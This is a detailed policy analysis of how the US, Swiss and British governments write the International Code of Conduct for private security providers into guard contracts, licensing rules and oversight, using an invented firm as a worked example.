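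The best argument for the Department's approach, though, is that the clause not only names a standard but also gives the Department ways to monitor and penalize contractors. Contractors must report every incident in which their guards fire a weapon, come under attack, or kill or injure someone. They must give investigators access to the guards and to relevant information. If a guard breaks the rules, the contracting officer can order the company to replace him at its own expense. Any breach of the clause goes into the databases that officials consult before awarding later contracts, and the company can lose its performance bonus, known as an award fee.

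On paper, the Defense Department can therefore act on a shooting without waiting for an auditor or the Association to reach a conclusion. The State Department's notice for WPS III does not give the State Department a comparable power, though its contracts may.

The wording on force is weaker than the rest. The contractor must make sure that guards "are briefed on and understand" their duty to obey the commander's rules on force. If a guard shot a bystander, the company could answer that it had briefed him properly, a defence much like the one the Code's wording allows. The Department could still have the guard removed, but it might struggle to show that the company itself had broken this part of the clause.

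### The case against it

As the 2016 respondent's proposal suggests, the most obvious weakness is that the Department has set a technical standard without requiring anyone qualified to check compliance. Checking whether a company really follows PSC.1 takes time and access to its records, and an accredited auditor is at least trained for the job. Under the clause, poor oversight by the Department does not excuse the contractor, which is sensible but does not ensure adequate oversight.

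Grespin, who at the time also handled government relations for a drone company, writes that most private security companies are "carefully administered professional enterprises" with very thorough quality control, but she gives no figures. If she is right, most of them could pass an audit without much trouble, and the Department would lose few bidders by asking for one.

Even a compulsory certificate would have left much of the guards' conduct unchecked. Suppose a Tarn guard on a convoy fires at a car that comes too close and kills the driver. At the next audit, the auditors would check whether Tarn had reported the shooting, investigated it and changed its training if the training was at fault. If Tarn had done all this, it would probably keep its certificate, since its management system had worked. But the Department could not learn from the certificate whether the guard had good reason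 to fire, or whether guards on other convoys had fired without reporting it.

Membership would let the driver's family complain to the Association, and the Association would monitor the company's work for all its clients. Neither the Defense clause nor a certificate provides for this. The clause covers only work under the contract and inside a designated area. If Tarn's guards beat up villagers at a mine in another country, Tarn would not have breached its Defense contract, and the contracting officer might never hear of it.

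Despite these advantages, membership can't replace the clause, because the Association acts slowly and cannot order a guard off a convoy. The Department could keep its clause and also give certified members of the Association credit when comparing bids. Section 833 seems to allow this, at least where their membership rests on a PSC.1 or ISO 18788 certificate.

### The rewriting of the rules in 2025 and 2026

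Executive Order 14275, issued in April 2025, called for the FAR to contain only what statute requires or sound procurement needs. Agencies have first carried this out through "class deviations", which tell contracting officers to use a new text in place of the published regulation. For the DFARS, formal rulemaking with public comment follows, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026).

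The FAR Council kept the federal security clause when it rewrote the chapter on foreign purchasing, which appeared on 30 September 2025 in its *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). In *FAR Class Deviation (Number 26-09) for FAR Part 25*, Courtney, the Department of Homeland Security's chief procurement officer, lists the clause among those kept "with no changes". The instructions on when to use it moved from subpart 25.3 to subpart 25.7, but Courtney describes them as "largely identical".

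The status of the Defense clause is less clear. Since 17 February 2026, contracting officers have used a new version of DFARS part 225 under *Class Deviation* (2026), which the Defense Department issued under the name it now uses, the Department of War. Subpart 225.3 previously specified when to insert the security clause, but in the new version it contains only the word "reserved".

The change is more likely a renumbering than a repeal. The federal rewrite emptied its own subpart 25.3 by moving the contents elsewhere, and the Department probably did the same. Section 833 also makes a repeal less likely, because it obliges the Department to require compliance with standards that the Secretary has found useful, and the executive order leaves in place whatever a statute requires. But readers cannot tell from the empty subpart whether the requirement for PSC.1 or ISO 18788 kept its wording in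 the move. A company bidding for Defense guard work now would need to check the tender itself for the clause. A company that signed before February 2026 remains bound by the clause in its contract unless the parties have amended it.

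## Signing the Code as a legal duty: Switzerland

Switzerland, where the Association is based, wrote the Code into law through the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), which came into force on 1 September 2015. The act requires companies that sell security services abroad from Switzerland to accede to the Code, whoever their clients are. It also requires federal authorities that hire guards in dangerous places abroad to check that the guards' employer has acceded.

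The duty on companies is a licensing rule, which restricts who may do a certain kind of business. The duty on federal authorities is a purchasing rule, like the American ones, and restricts only whom one customer may hire. A company that fails a purchasing rule loses that customer, while one that fails a licensing rule has to stop serving all customers, at least from the country in question, and its managers may be taken to court.

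The Federal Office of Justice (BJ)'s *Erläuternder Bericht des BJ zur Verordnung über die im Ausland erbrachten privaten Sicherheitsdienstleistungen* (2015), a commentary on the detailed rules under the act, describes a system of prohibitions combined with prior declaration. A company tells the government what it plans to do, waits for an answer, and may go ahead unless the government objects, so strictly speaking Switzerland does not issue licences.

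### What companies in Switzerland must do

The cantons regulate guards inside Switzerland, so the federal act deals with work abroad. It applies to companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland, recruit or train people in Switzerland for such work, or run or control a security company from Switzerland. A holding company in Zurich with one employee and a guard subsidiary in Iraq would have to comply.

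The act defines security services broadly, to include searching and detaining people, running prisons, maintaining weapons systems, training foreign soldiers or police, and private intelligence work. Bodyguarding and guarding property count only in complex environments.

Under Article 7, companies "must become signatories" to the 9 November 2010 version of the Code. Before starting a job, a company must describe it to the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the Swiss foreign ministry, and prove that it has signed the Code. The ministry has 14 days to say whether it will open a review, though in an emergency it tries to answer within two working days. A review should take 30 days, but the ministry can extend it. The ministry normally needs the agreement of economic and defence officials to decide the case, and if they disagree, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decides.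 Declaring a job is free, but the company pays 150 to 350 francs an hour for a review.

The ministry must ban work that conflicts with Swiss security, neutrality, foreign policy or international law. Under Article 14 it must also ban, in full or in part, the activity of a company that "does not comply with the provisions of the Code of Conduct". Paragraph 14 of the Code states that it creates no new legal obligations, but the Swiss act lets the ministry enforce the Code against companies without needing a contract. Anyone who violates a ban risks up to a year in prison or a monetary penalty, and the ministry may order the company's dissolution.

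According to the February 2025 edition of the FDFA's *Guidelines to the Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad*, subcontractors must also accede to the Code, even if they are in another country and the act would not otherwise apply to them.

### From signing to joining

Companies cannot literally "become signatories" to the Code, because the current version no longer has a signatory status. The problem is partly one of translation. English is not an official language in Switzerland, and the Italian text of Article 7 that the Swiss Federal Assembly adopted uses *aderire*, which means to accede or join. The Federal Office of Justice paraphrases the duty with the German verb *beitreten*, which means much the same.

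The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), which took effect on the same day as the act, settles most of the question. Under Article 2, a company counts as having acceded if it is a member of the Association. That wording alone could allow other ways to accede, but the Bundesamt für Justiz explains that companies subject to the act must join, because the Association's statutes require membership of any company that wants to accede to the Code. Article 9 fits this reading. A company that leaves the Association or is excluded from it must notify the ministry immediately. Unless the reasons rule out a return, the ministry asks the company to rejoin within six months and must ban some or all of its activities if it doesn't.

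Swiss law doesn't require companies to be certified. According to the commentary, provisional membership is enough, and transitional membership, which the Association was introducing in 2017, seems to be today's equivalent. Anyssa Boyer is therefore wrong to write, in a case study of Switzerland for ICoCA, that Swiss law requires companies to be "ICoCA certified". She also writes that before 2015 the ministry's crisis management centre helped to choose an ICoCA-certified company for a short mission that a Swiss embassy in North Africa was running in a neighbouring country. The Association had not yet approved its certification procedure at that time, so she has probably confused membership with certification again.

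The position of affiliates is less clear because the Swiss ordinance mentions only members, as do the guidelines where they explain accession. The ordinance doesn't mention suspension either. A suspended company apparently still counts as having acceded, though the ministry could act against it for breaking the Code.

The guidelines allow one substitute for membership. A company that cannot join the Association for reasons outside its control may ask the Association to confirm this and give the ministry the confirmation instead. This exception probably matters most to arms manufacturers and investigation agencies, because the act covers much work that the 2010 Code, which focuses on guards and armed staff, does not. A parent company can use the exception only if the company that does the work abroad has itself acceded.

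The act and the ordinance both refer to the 2010 text of the Code, but a company that joins the Association today commits itself to the current version. Article 7 allows the ministry to adopt amendments. Until it does, a company that broke only a newer rule could face action by the Association without having given the ministry a clear ground for a ban.

Tarn Guarding, the invented firm, signed the Code in 2010 but never joined the Association. If it opened an office in Geneva and won a contract to guard a mine in a war zone, the ordinance would require it to join before sending anyone there, even if the mine's owner had never heard of the Code. Tarn could argue that its letter had made it a signatory, but the letter would not satisfy the ordinance.

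### What federal buyers must check

Articles 30 to 36 apply to the government as a customer. They let federal authorities hire companies abroad to protect people or guard property. Before signing a contract, the authority must make sure, among other things, that the company is solvent, has proper internal controls and carries adequate insurance. Article 31 also requires the authority to establish the company's good reputation through "adherence to the Code of Conduct" and compliance with its provisions, backed by evidence such as experience, references or "membership of a professional association".

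That last phrase refers to any professional association and is only one of several kinds of supporting evidence, so it does not create a membership rule. The rule that authorities may hire only members of the Association comes from three provisions read together, though the act never states it explicitly. Article 31 requires adherence to the Code, Article 7 extends the duty to accede to companies under the paragraph on federal hiring, and the ordinance equates accession with membership.

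The FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026) likewise states that Swiss embassies and other missions in complex environments may contract only with members. Article 17 of the ordinance also supports this reading, because it requires the ministry to encourage companies to join in regions where the Association has no members. That would hardly be necessary if missions there could hire non-members.

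The purchasing rule covers companies that the licensing rule cannot. A security company in the Caribbean with no Swiss office, owner or recruiter doesn't have to declare its activities to the Swiss government. But it has to join the Association if it wants to guard a Swiss embassy in a complex environment, and membership then covers its work for other customers too.

Parliament gave authorities some leeway, but not over the Code. An authority may hire a company without liability insurance if the insurance would cost the company too much and the risk is low. It may also hire guards who lack some of the required training if no better company is available locally and it cannot get the protection any other way. Such a contract may last at most six months and must set out how the company will close the gap. The act has no similar exception for companies outside the Association, so on paper an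 embassy has more freedom to hire partly trained guards than well-trained guards whose employer has refused to join.

### Complex environments and everywhere else

These rules apply only when the federal government hires security companies in complex environments. Parliament took that term from the Code during its debates on the bill, and the ordinance keeps most of the Code's definition. An environment counts as complex only if there is unrest or instability, the rule of law is seriously damaged, and the state is struggling to cope.

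The area can be a whole country or one region. An epidemic can count as a natural disaster, according to the Federal Office of Justice, and unrest can have any cause, including organised crime that weakens the state. The Code also covers places where the state's capacity is merely "diminished", but the Swiss government dropped that word to exclude states that a disaster has overwhelmed only briefly.

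A separate ordinance, the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on the Use of Private Security Companies* (2015, SR 124), covers protection work inside Switzerland and in all other places abroad. It copies much of the act, including the checks on solvency and training. But it lets a company prove its good reputation through experience, references or adherence to "a code of conduct", and it doesn't name a particular code. The Federal Office of Justice confirms in its *Erläuternder Bericht des BJ zur Verordnung über den Einsatz von privaten Sicherheitsunternehmen* (2015) that authorities need not restrict themselves to companies that have acceded to the Code.

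| Situation | Must the company belong to the Association? |
|---|---|
| Company in Switzerland guards a mine in a complex environment for a private client | Yes, under the licensing rule |
| Company in Switzerland only guards a hotel in a calm country | No |
| Local company guards a Swiss embassy in a complex environment | Yes, under the purchasing rule |
| Local company guards a Swiss embassy in a calm country | No, but the ministry recommends members |
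| Local company with no Swiss link guards a private mine abroad | No |

The case study's claim that Switzerland works only with members "in all different environments, whether complex or not" is too strong, because the ministry only advises embassies in calm countries to prefer members. Tarn could guard the Swiss embassy in one of those countries based on its references and PSC.1 certificate, unless the embassy asked for more.

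The licensing rule is stricter in one respect, because searching people counts as a security service wherever it takes place. According to the guidelines, a company in Switzerland whose guards search visitors at that hotel would have to declare the whole job, and therefore join, even though the country is calm. A Swiss embassy there could hire a local non-member for the same work.

Countries can also change category. In 2017 the ministry's security policy staff and crisis management centre reviewed the list of complex environments every quarter, according to the FDFA's *2017 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2018). Neither ordinance specifies what an embassy should do if its host country joins the list during a contract with a non-member.

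### The model contract

Both ordinances require the ministry to supply a model contract for guard work abroad. The FDFA (2017) prepared a version that cites SR 124 and therefore falls under the rules for places outside complex environments. It has blanks for the federal authority, the company, and the property or staff to be protected, and its recitals are optional. In the opening clause, the authority ("Client") delegates the protection work to the company ("Contractor"). The 2025 annual report refers to several model contracts in various languages, along with model job specifications.

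The ordinances set the main contract terms, which are nearly the same for dangerous and calm places. The company must disclose who its guards are, give progress information on request and write a report for the authority. It must immediately replace any guard who lacks the necessary skills or is harming the work. It must also immediately report any use of force by its staff, including in self-defence.

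Guards abroad normally work unarmed. If the situation calls for weapons, the contract must state this. Guards may use force or police measures, such as searches, only with the Federal Council's permission, except in self-defence or an emergency. A company cannot subcontract the work without the authority's written consent. Every contract must include penalties for non-performance, but the ordinances do not set the amounts or require the authority to terminate the contract.

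Neither list of compulsory terms includes a promise to comply with the Code, but the lists are not exhaustive, so an authority can add such a promise. In a complex environment, another term partly makes up for the omission by requiring the company to report immediately if it no longer meets "the requirements for the company", which include adherence to the Code and compliance with it. A company that loses its membership must therefore tell its client or break the contract. Under SR 124 the same term has much less effect, because the company may never have had to accede to the Code.

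### What the yearly reports count

The ministry reports each year on declarations of planned activities, not on companies or contracts. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from news.save.ch's *Private security services abroad*, and those for 2024 from the Swiss Federal Council's *Private security services provided abroad in 2024* (2025). The remaining figures come from the ministry's own reports.

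| Period | Declarations | Reviews opened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to December 2016 | 316 | 6 |
| 2017 | 459 | 18 |
| 2022 | 95 | 2 |
| 2023 | 95 | 1 |
| 2024 | 111 | 1 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1 |

Declarations fell by more than 80 per cent between 2017 and 2025, but the number of companies making them fell only from 24 to 21. Bodyguarding and guarding in complex environments made up most of the 2017 total, with 279 declarations, largely for small jobs that companies repeated many times. In 2025 companies declared eight bodyguarding jobs and no guarding of property. Some of the fall may be due to changes in paperwork, since the guidelines now let a company put repeated jobs into one "framework declaration" and renew it every six months. From 2021 the government also exempted some services linked to arms exports, and in 2025 the ministry narrowed its definition of intelligence work.

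Those changes do not explain why reviews dropped so suddenly. The ministry opened 16 in 2018 and 26 in 2019, but only 3 in 2020, before the exemption took effect. The 2025 report does not explain the drop. Companies may have learned which jobs would cause trouble and stopped proposing them, or the ministry may have become easier to satisfy.

Bans are rare. In 2017 the ministry reviewed 18 activities. It allowed 13 and banned two, and companies withdrew the other three. Both bans concerned logistical support for armed or security forces in the Middle East. The ministry feared human rights violations in one case and damage to regional stability in the other, so neither ban was based on the Code. It banned nothing from 2023 to 2025, although its only review in 2025 was still open at the end of that year.

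Criminal cases are rare too. After the ministry filed a complaint in 2023, the federal prosecutor penalised one person for negligently failing to declare an activity and dropped the case against two others. The ministry filed two more complaints in 2025. According to the annual report, one of them alleged a possible breach of the ban on taking direct part in hostilities. The press release on the same report, the Swiss Federal Council's *Private security services provided abroad in 2025* (2026), nevertheless says the ministry found no evidence of services that might involve direct participation. The press release may refer only to activities companies had declared, but it doesn't say so.

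### Embassies and the companies that would not join

The evidence on the purchasing rule is anecdotal. Neither the 2017 report nor the 2025 report gives the number of security contracts Swiss authorities hold abroad, how many of them are in complex environments, or how many of the contractors are members. The declaration figures cannot fill this gap, because a local guard company with no Swiss link files no declaration.

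The 2017 report describes three difficult cases. In one, in a Caribbean country, the company that guarded the embassy's offices and residences joined the Association in March 2017 on the embassy's recommendation. In another, in the Middle East, the Swiss development agency relied on a non-governmental organisation to arrange security for its few field trips. The organisation was willing to apply for membership but had little money or staff, and the ministry was helping it apply.

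The third case involved an embassy in a South American country on the list of complex environments. Its guard company promised in its contract to join within a year, but then referred the matter to its parent company in the United States, which decided not to join. The embassy kept the company on "for the time being" while it looked at other options, under a transitional rule that gave authorities until 1 September 2018 to bring old contracts into line.

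The delay was lawful, because the contract predated the new rules and the deadline was still some months away when the ministry published its report. But the company had broken a written promise and still kept the work. The American parent evidently did not value one embassy's business enough to accept outside monitoring.

The ministry was more confident in its 2025 report. It says several companies have joined in recent years because embassies told them clearly that only members could work for Switzerland in a complex environment. This claim deserves some caution because the ministry is describing its own success and doesn't name the companies or say how many there were, but it is consistent with the Caribbean case. The report mentions no exceptions, so either every Swiss embassy in a complex environment now has a member to guard it, or the ministry has stopped publishing the exceptions.

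## A promise to comply: the United Kingdom

The British Foreign Office's contracts and tenders for Iraq, Somalia and Angola have required guard companies to comply with the Code. The ministry encourages companies to join the Association but does not claim to hire only members. It can therefore act on misconduct directly, but it has to check compliance itself.

The ministry was the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) until 2020, when it became the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). Its larger guard tenders usually have two stages. Companies first fill in a pre-qualification questionnaire, which officials use to decide who may bid. Officials then send the selected companies an invitation to tender and compare their bids on quality and price. The Code can come up at either stage and again in the contract, with different consequences in each case.

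### Two tenders for Iraq

In November 2014 someone asked the government, under freedom of information law, whether it had assessed the companies protecting British officials in Iraq against particular paragraphs of the Montreux Document, the Code and PSC.1, and whether it had repeated the assessments later. The reply, the FCO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2014), quotes questions and clauses from two tenders and outlines how officials monitor contracts, but it does not describe any assessment against those paragraphs.

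The first tender took place in 2008/09, before the Code existed, so the Foreign Office used the Montreux Document, then only months old. In the questionnaire, it told companies to read part one, especially the paragraphs on the duties of security companies and their staff. Companies had to state, yes or no, whether they would comply and would instruct their staff to do so. They also had to say whether they had a written policy on this and, if not, how soon they could produce one.

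The confirmation probably added little in law, because part one mostly restates existing duties. At the second stage, the Foreign Office required bidders to submit a plan for training their staff in these duties, and the winner would have to report on the training every six months. It is much easier for an official to check whether a report has arrived and whether the guards took the course than whether a company respects international humanitarian law.

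By the second tender, in 2012/13, hundreds of companies had signed the Code. The Foreign Office asked each company about the Code in questions that all had a maximum score of zero. Each was asked to confirm that it had signed, would comply fully with the Code and any standards that followed from it, and would instruct its staff and subcontractors to do the same. A company that answered "no" could say whether it had a written policy on complying with the Code or with "any other standards which you have established within your organisation", and attach a copy.

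The main question was badly drafted. It asked at once whether a company had signed the Code and whether it would comply, so a company that had never signed but was willing to comply had to answer "no". It also cited a document dated 8 October 2010, apparently a draft, since companies signed the final text a month later. That mistake probably did no harm, because the Foreign Office attached a copy of the Code to both the invitation to tender and the contract.

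The Foreign Office could not have asked for much more at the time. The Association did not open until September 2013, so no company could be a member, and PSC.1 was so new that few companies could have held a certificate.

### What an unscored question can do

Officials could not give a company extra points for having signed the Code, because the maximum score was zero. They may still have been able to exclude a company that hadn't signed, since buyers often leave pass-or-fail questions unscored. The FCO described the questionnaire as a test of "general eligibility to tender", but did not say which answers would make a company ineligible.

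The follow-up questions suggest that answering "no" did not by itself disqualify a company, since there would be little point in asking a disqualified company for a policy. It is unclear what happened to a company that had neither signed the Code nor written a policy.

Even if the Foreign Office never excluded anyone over these answers, the question may have led some companies to sign before they bid. Signing took only a letter, and a company that wanted the work would probably rather sign than explain to a large customer why it hadn't. The reply contains no evidence of how many companies signed for this reason.

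The answers could also matter after the award. Under English law, a company that wins a contract by making a false statement may face a claim for misrepresentation. The Foreign Office has since put a similar protection into at least one contract, *CTPF Somalia; Police Training Facility Guarding and Maintenance Contract in Somalia* (2023). In it, the contractor guarantees that all its statements in the selection questionnaire and the bid are still true and not misleading, except those that the contract has replaced or the company has already corrected in writing. Under such a clause, a false claim to have signed the Code would itself be a breach of contract.

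This protection works better for facts than for promises. Tarn Guarding, the invented firm that signed by letter in 2010 and never joined the Association, could truthfully have answered "yes" to the part about signing. If its guards later broke the Code, that alone would not prove its promise to comply was false when made. The Foreign Office would need evidence that Tarn never meant to comply, or would have to rely on the contract.

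### What the Iraq contract required

The questionnaire allowed a company to get through the first stage with its own policy, but the contract required every winner to comply with the Code.

The Foreign Office stated the duty to comply more than once. Its statement of requirements said that the contractor "shall comply" with the Code and with Iraqi law on private security. One contract clause required the company to work "in full accordance" with the Code, the Montreux Document and any standards that followed from them, such as PSC.1. Another required compliance with PSC.1 "as implemented in the UK via the UK Accreditation Service", and with any international standards that followed from it. If the contract was still running when ISO 18788 appeared in 2015, this wording could cover the new standard without an amendment, whereas the US Defense Department had to revise its clause to accept it.

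It is not clear whether the company also needed a certificate. The UK Accreditation Service normally leaves audits of security companies to the certification bodies it accredits, so the Foreign Office may have meant that one of those bodies had to certify the company. But the clause requires "compliance", and the reply does not mention asking anyone for a certificate. A company with good records and no certificate could reasonably have argued that it was complying with the contract.

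To detect breaches of these clauses, the Foreign Office relied on its own security managers in the country, regular review meetings in London, and visits by overseas security advisers at least once a year and usually every six months. It could also set performance indicators, for example on weapons handling and shooting tests.

People who know the work make these checks often, but they make them for the customer, which mainly wants to know whether the guards protect its staff. The reply doesn't indicate whether the advisers ever asked people living near the embassy how the guards treated them.

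### What the public notices reveal

The table shows the wording used in the later tenders. The type of document matters because a tender notice is an advertisement and leaves out most of the terms.

| Document | The Code | PSC.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq contract, 2012/13 | Must comply; copy attached | Must comply |
| Iraq notice, 2021 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Somalia contract, 2023 | Must comply with the 2021 text | Named as an example of a standard to follow |
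| Overseas missions notice, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Geneva notice, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Luanda statement of requirements, for a 2026 start | Must comply; no version given | Not mentioned |

The FCDO's notice *Provision of Security Guarding Services in Iraq* (2021) was for mobile and static guards in Baghdad and Erbil over 36 months. FCDO (2023) advertised a contract worth an estimated £20 million to guard missions overseas, and stated that the award criteria appeared only in the procurement documents. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contracts website, lists a contract worth about £14 million for guards in several countries from October 2024 to September 2027. This contract probably came from the 2023 tender, since the subject and length match.

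The notices don't show that the Foreign Office had dropped the Code. In 2012/13 it put the Code in the questionnaire, the statement of requirements and the contract, none of which is part of a notice. When the State Department advertised WPS III, it said publicly that the winners would need a letter from the Association. But a company that reads the British notices can't tell whether joining the Association would help it win, so the notices give it no reason to join in advance.

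In its Geneva notice, *The Provision of Security Guarding Services to the UK Mission* (FCDO, 2024), the Foreign Office asked for compliance with "all contractual obligations, national and international laws". The Code is not a law, so it would apply only if the contract included it. The Foreign Office also reserved the right to hold a reverse auction, in which bidders compete by lowering their prices. This can work against a promise to comply. Any bidder can make the promise for free, but a company that means to keep it has to pay for training and vetting, so it can be underbid by a less careful rival.

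### The Somalia contract

In October 2023 the Foreign Office hired Hart Security, a company with its registered office in Cyprus, to guard and maintain a police training centre at Mogadishu airport. Britain funds and mentors the Somali counter-terrorism police who use the centre. The contract required six guards around the clock, each with an assault rifle and at least 120 rounds, as well as a caretaker and a labourer. It was worth about £413,000 for the first 17 months.

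The Foreign Office drafted the Code requirement more carefully here than it did for Iraq. The company must comply with the Code "dated 10 December 2021", so it is clear which version applies. The contract also defines a private security company by its activities, so a contractor could not avoid the Code by calling itself a maintenance firm.

Choosing the 2021 text lets a contractor outside the Association argue, as Tarn could, that the duties fall only on members and affiliates. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the clause with almost no effect on such a company.

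The contract deals better with the problem that the Code often obliges a company only to "require" good conduct of its guards. The guarding service must include acting "responsibly and respectfully" towards visitors, even unauthorised ones, with due regard to their human rights. The contractor is also responsible for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own. If a guard beat an intruder, the FCDO could rely on these terms without having to show that the company's instructions were at fault.

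It could then bar the guard from the site or give the company a deadline to fix the problem. It could end the contract immediately over a serious breach that the company could not remedy, or had failed to remedy within 25 working days. It could also end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. This may be the most useful power when officials distrust a contractor but can't prove that it broke the Code.

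The intruder would have far fewer options, because the contract gives outsiders no right to enforce any of its terms. He might still sue the guard or the company for assault, but not for breaking the promise to follow the Code. If the contractor did not belong to the Association, the intruder could not complain there either. Only the Foreign Office could enforce the Code's rules on force under the contract, even though those rules exist largely to protect people like him.

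### The Luanda tender

British Embassy Luanda's *Provision of Security Services for British Embassy in Luanda, Angola* sets out requirements for unarmed guards at the embassy compound, a quick reaction force that could arrive within ten minutes, an operations room and out-of-hours drivers. The contract was due to start on 1 May 2026 and run for three years, with two possible one-year extensions.

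Its sentence on the Code is almost the same as the one for Iraq in 2012/13, with Angolan law in place of Iraqi law. Both give the same incorrect title for the Code. The embassy seems to have reused an old document without revising it carefully. The form for scoring the contractor still refers to the "FCO", which had ceased to exist more than five years before the contract was due to start, and another passage gives 2 March 2026 as the date for delivering the services.

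The requirements do not mention membership of the Association, PSC.1 or any certificate for the company's management system. In Iraq, however, the Foreign Office required PSC.1 in the contract clauses and not in the statement of requirements, and it may have done the same for Luanda.

The missing date matters more in Luanda than it would in Baghdad, because the 2010 text applies only to complex environments. A contractor could argue that it had promised to follow the 2010 version, which did not apply in Luanda. The embassy would probably win, because otherwise the promise would be meaningless. But the Foreign Office already had wording in the Somalia contract that would have avoided the dispute.

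The embassy was much more precise about penalties. It may deduct 10 per cent of the monthly fee for each property affected every time one of these things happens:

- a guard arrives more than 30 minutes late or not at all, falls asleep or leaves the compound while on duty
- a post is empty
- guards lack proper equipment or miss their patrols
- the reaction force is late, does not turn up, lacks equipment or vehicles, or fails to follow agreed procedures on an emergency call

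The last item could cover misconduct during a call-out if the agreed procedures include rules on force, but nothing on the list covers a guard who beats a visitor at the gate.

The performance indicators have the same gap. Officials score the contractor on 15 subjects, each with its own weight, and a company that fully meets every target gets 232 points. None of the subjects is the use of force or compliance with the Code. The closest is the requirement to report all incidents and complaints within 24 hours, which carries the same weight as the state of the guards' uniforms and slightly less than training. A company that promptly reported a beating and dealt with it to the embassy's satisfaction could still get full marks, though it would lose points if it hid the beating and the embassy found out.

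A fixed deduction suits lateness, which is common and minor and which officials can prove from a log, but a 10 per cent deduction would be an inappropriate penalty for beating someone. For serious misconduct, the British Embassy Luanda can have a guard removed immediately, and it reserves the right to suspend or end the contract if it believes the company will not meet its responsibilities. The company must also run a grievance procedure that outsiders can use and that offers "effective remedies", a phrase from the Code.

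The embassy can use these powers only if somebody notices a breach. Its security manager reviews performance every week against a form that covers patrols, alarms and uniforms, so the manager will look for problems with those. The embassy could have added a line for complaints from the public and every use of force. It did something similar for wages, recommending starting pay of at least 150 dollars a month after deductions, expecting rises of at least 10 per cent a year, and making payment of the minimum salaries one of the 15 indicators. Compliance with the Code depends on a single sentence, with no regular check like the one for pay.

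### Membership "where necessary"

Simon Manley, then Britain's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, set out the policy on membership in *The United Kingdom*, a 2024 statement for the Association (ICoCA). Asked what governments could gain by giving preference to the Association's companies, he replied that Britain wants its contractors to follow the Code, the Montreux Document and the standards based on them. On membership he wrote, "We encourage ICoCA membership where necessary". He added that members protect "some" British missions, which implies that other companies protect the rest.

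Manley did not explain what makes membership necessary. He may have meant work in dangerous places, as in the Swiss rule, armed work, or work in countries with enough members to choose from. He also said that Britain's national action plan on business and human rights sets out the country's approach and refers strongly to the Code.

A flexible rule has practical advantages. A company in Luanda must hold Angolan licences, and an embassy that also insisted on membership might have very few bidders left. The Swiss embassy in South America whose contractor refused to join had to keep that company while it looked for another, whereas a British embassy could keep the contractor without seeking a replacement. Membership also takes money and staff time, which a small local company may not recover from one embassy contract. The risks also vary greatly between contracts, such as one for six riflemen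 at Mogadishu airport and one for a guard at an office in Geneva.

Britain also supports the Code outside its own contracts. It sits on the Association's board and has paid for visits to companies in Iraq, Kenya, Tanzania, South Sudan and Uganda. It funded a guide to preventing sexual exploitation and abuse, and then an online course based on the guide. In 2022, 1,800 people from 52 companies completed the course. This support can reach guards who will never work for a British embassy, though course completions are not evidence of better behaviour afterwards.

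The main objection is that nobody outside the Foreign Office can tell whether it is following its policy. If an embassy in a war zone hires a non-member, officials can say membership was not necessary there, and without a published test no one can show they are wrong. The flexibility may also let an embassy choose the easiest option even where good members are available.

A company that can win British government contracts by promising to comply with the code also has less reason to pay for membership and accept monitoring, especially if its rivals do neither. Britain's choice matters more than most countries' because, as Manley noted, many of the leading companies are based there.

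Manley's own case for certification also counts against the policy. He wrote that hiring a certified company reduces the buyer's "due diligence burden", the work of checking a company before and after hiring it. An embassy that hires a company outside the Association has to do more of that work itself. This is reasonable if the embassy has the staff and knows what to ask, but the Luanda form suggests that the embassy may not be asking the right questions.

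The Foreign Office could answer these objections while keeping most of the flexibility. It could require contractors to be members for armed work and for work in places it considers dangerous, and let an embassy make an exception if the embassy recorded and published its reasons. Where no suitable member exists, the Foreign Office could give the winning company a year to join, as long as it decided in advance what would happen if the company missed the deadline.

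## Checks and penalties after the contract is signed

A government that puts conditions in a guard contract must also check whether the company meets them and be willing to act if it doesn't. The US Defense Department's oversight of its security contractors is well documented because Congress ordered an audit of it.

GAO's audit, *Private Security Contractors* (2021), ran from March 2020 to July 2021. The auditors compared contract and staff records from 2009 to 2019 and interviewed officials and outside bodies. They also read seven contracts, which they chose by place and type of work and did not treat as a representative sample. They assessed the Department against its own instruction on security contractors and the federal government's general standards for internal control. They did not set out to test whether any company followed PSC.1 or the Code.

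### A customer that could not list its guards

The number of armed guards on Department of Defense contracts in Afghanistan rose from about 3,100 in 2009 to about 16,400 in 2010. By early 2021, security contractors had about 1,500 staff there. But neither the Department nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could produce a full list of the Department's security contracts or the people working under them.

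The federal contracts database lists each contract under the main thing the government bought. GAO gives the example of a contract for $1,000 of translation and $500 of guarding, which would appear only as a translation contract. An Army auditor described a real case in Afghanistan, where a construction company's contract included guards for the buildings under construction. A search for guard companies would have missed it. GAO's search by the service code that officials had suggested also returned companies classified under flight training and pet care.

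The staff records had similar problems. A search for the job title "security guard" left out eight other titles whose holders may do guard work. Some people listed as intelligence analysts had permission to carry weapons, and GAO could not tell whether they were guarding anything or armed only for their own protection.

Without a complete list of contracts, nobody can check whether all of them contain the right clause. Among the seven contracts, GAO found that some in peacetime locations included a standard security clause and others did not. This was lawful, since the clause is required only in areas of military operations. Officials at one regional command said they added it voluntarily in fragile countries for the extra oversight. A guard company's duties could therefore depend on which command it worked for.

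### Who was checking the certificates

In 2016, the Defense Department refused to require contractors to produce a certificate. Five years later, its logistics officials told GAO that the Department validated compliance with PSC.1 or ISO 18788 through certification by an outside auditor, and that they had told contracting officers this through a website. But in April 2021, the website left contracting officers to specify what evidence was acceptable, and the logistics officials had not looked into what evidence the officers were accepting.

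One Army office manages most of these contracts, including one from 2018 worth about $4 billion. GAO then asked the office whether it required certificates, and officials there could not answer even after doing some research.

The logistics office kept a list of known security companies and their certification status. Between October 2016 and April 2020, the number of certified companies on it ranged from 32 to 97. The office kept the list for its own use and did not share it with contracting officers. GAO compared the list with the staff records and found that about 12 per cent of the people with the title "security guard" worked for companies not listed as certified.

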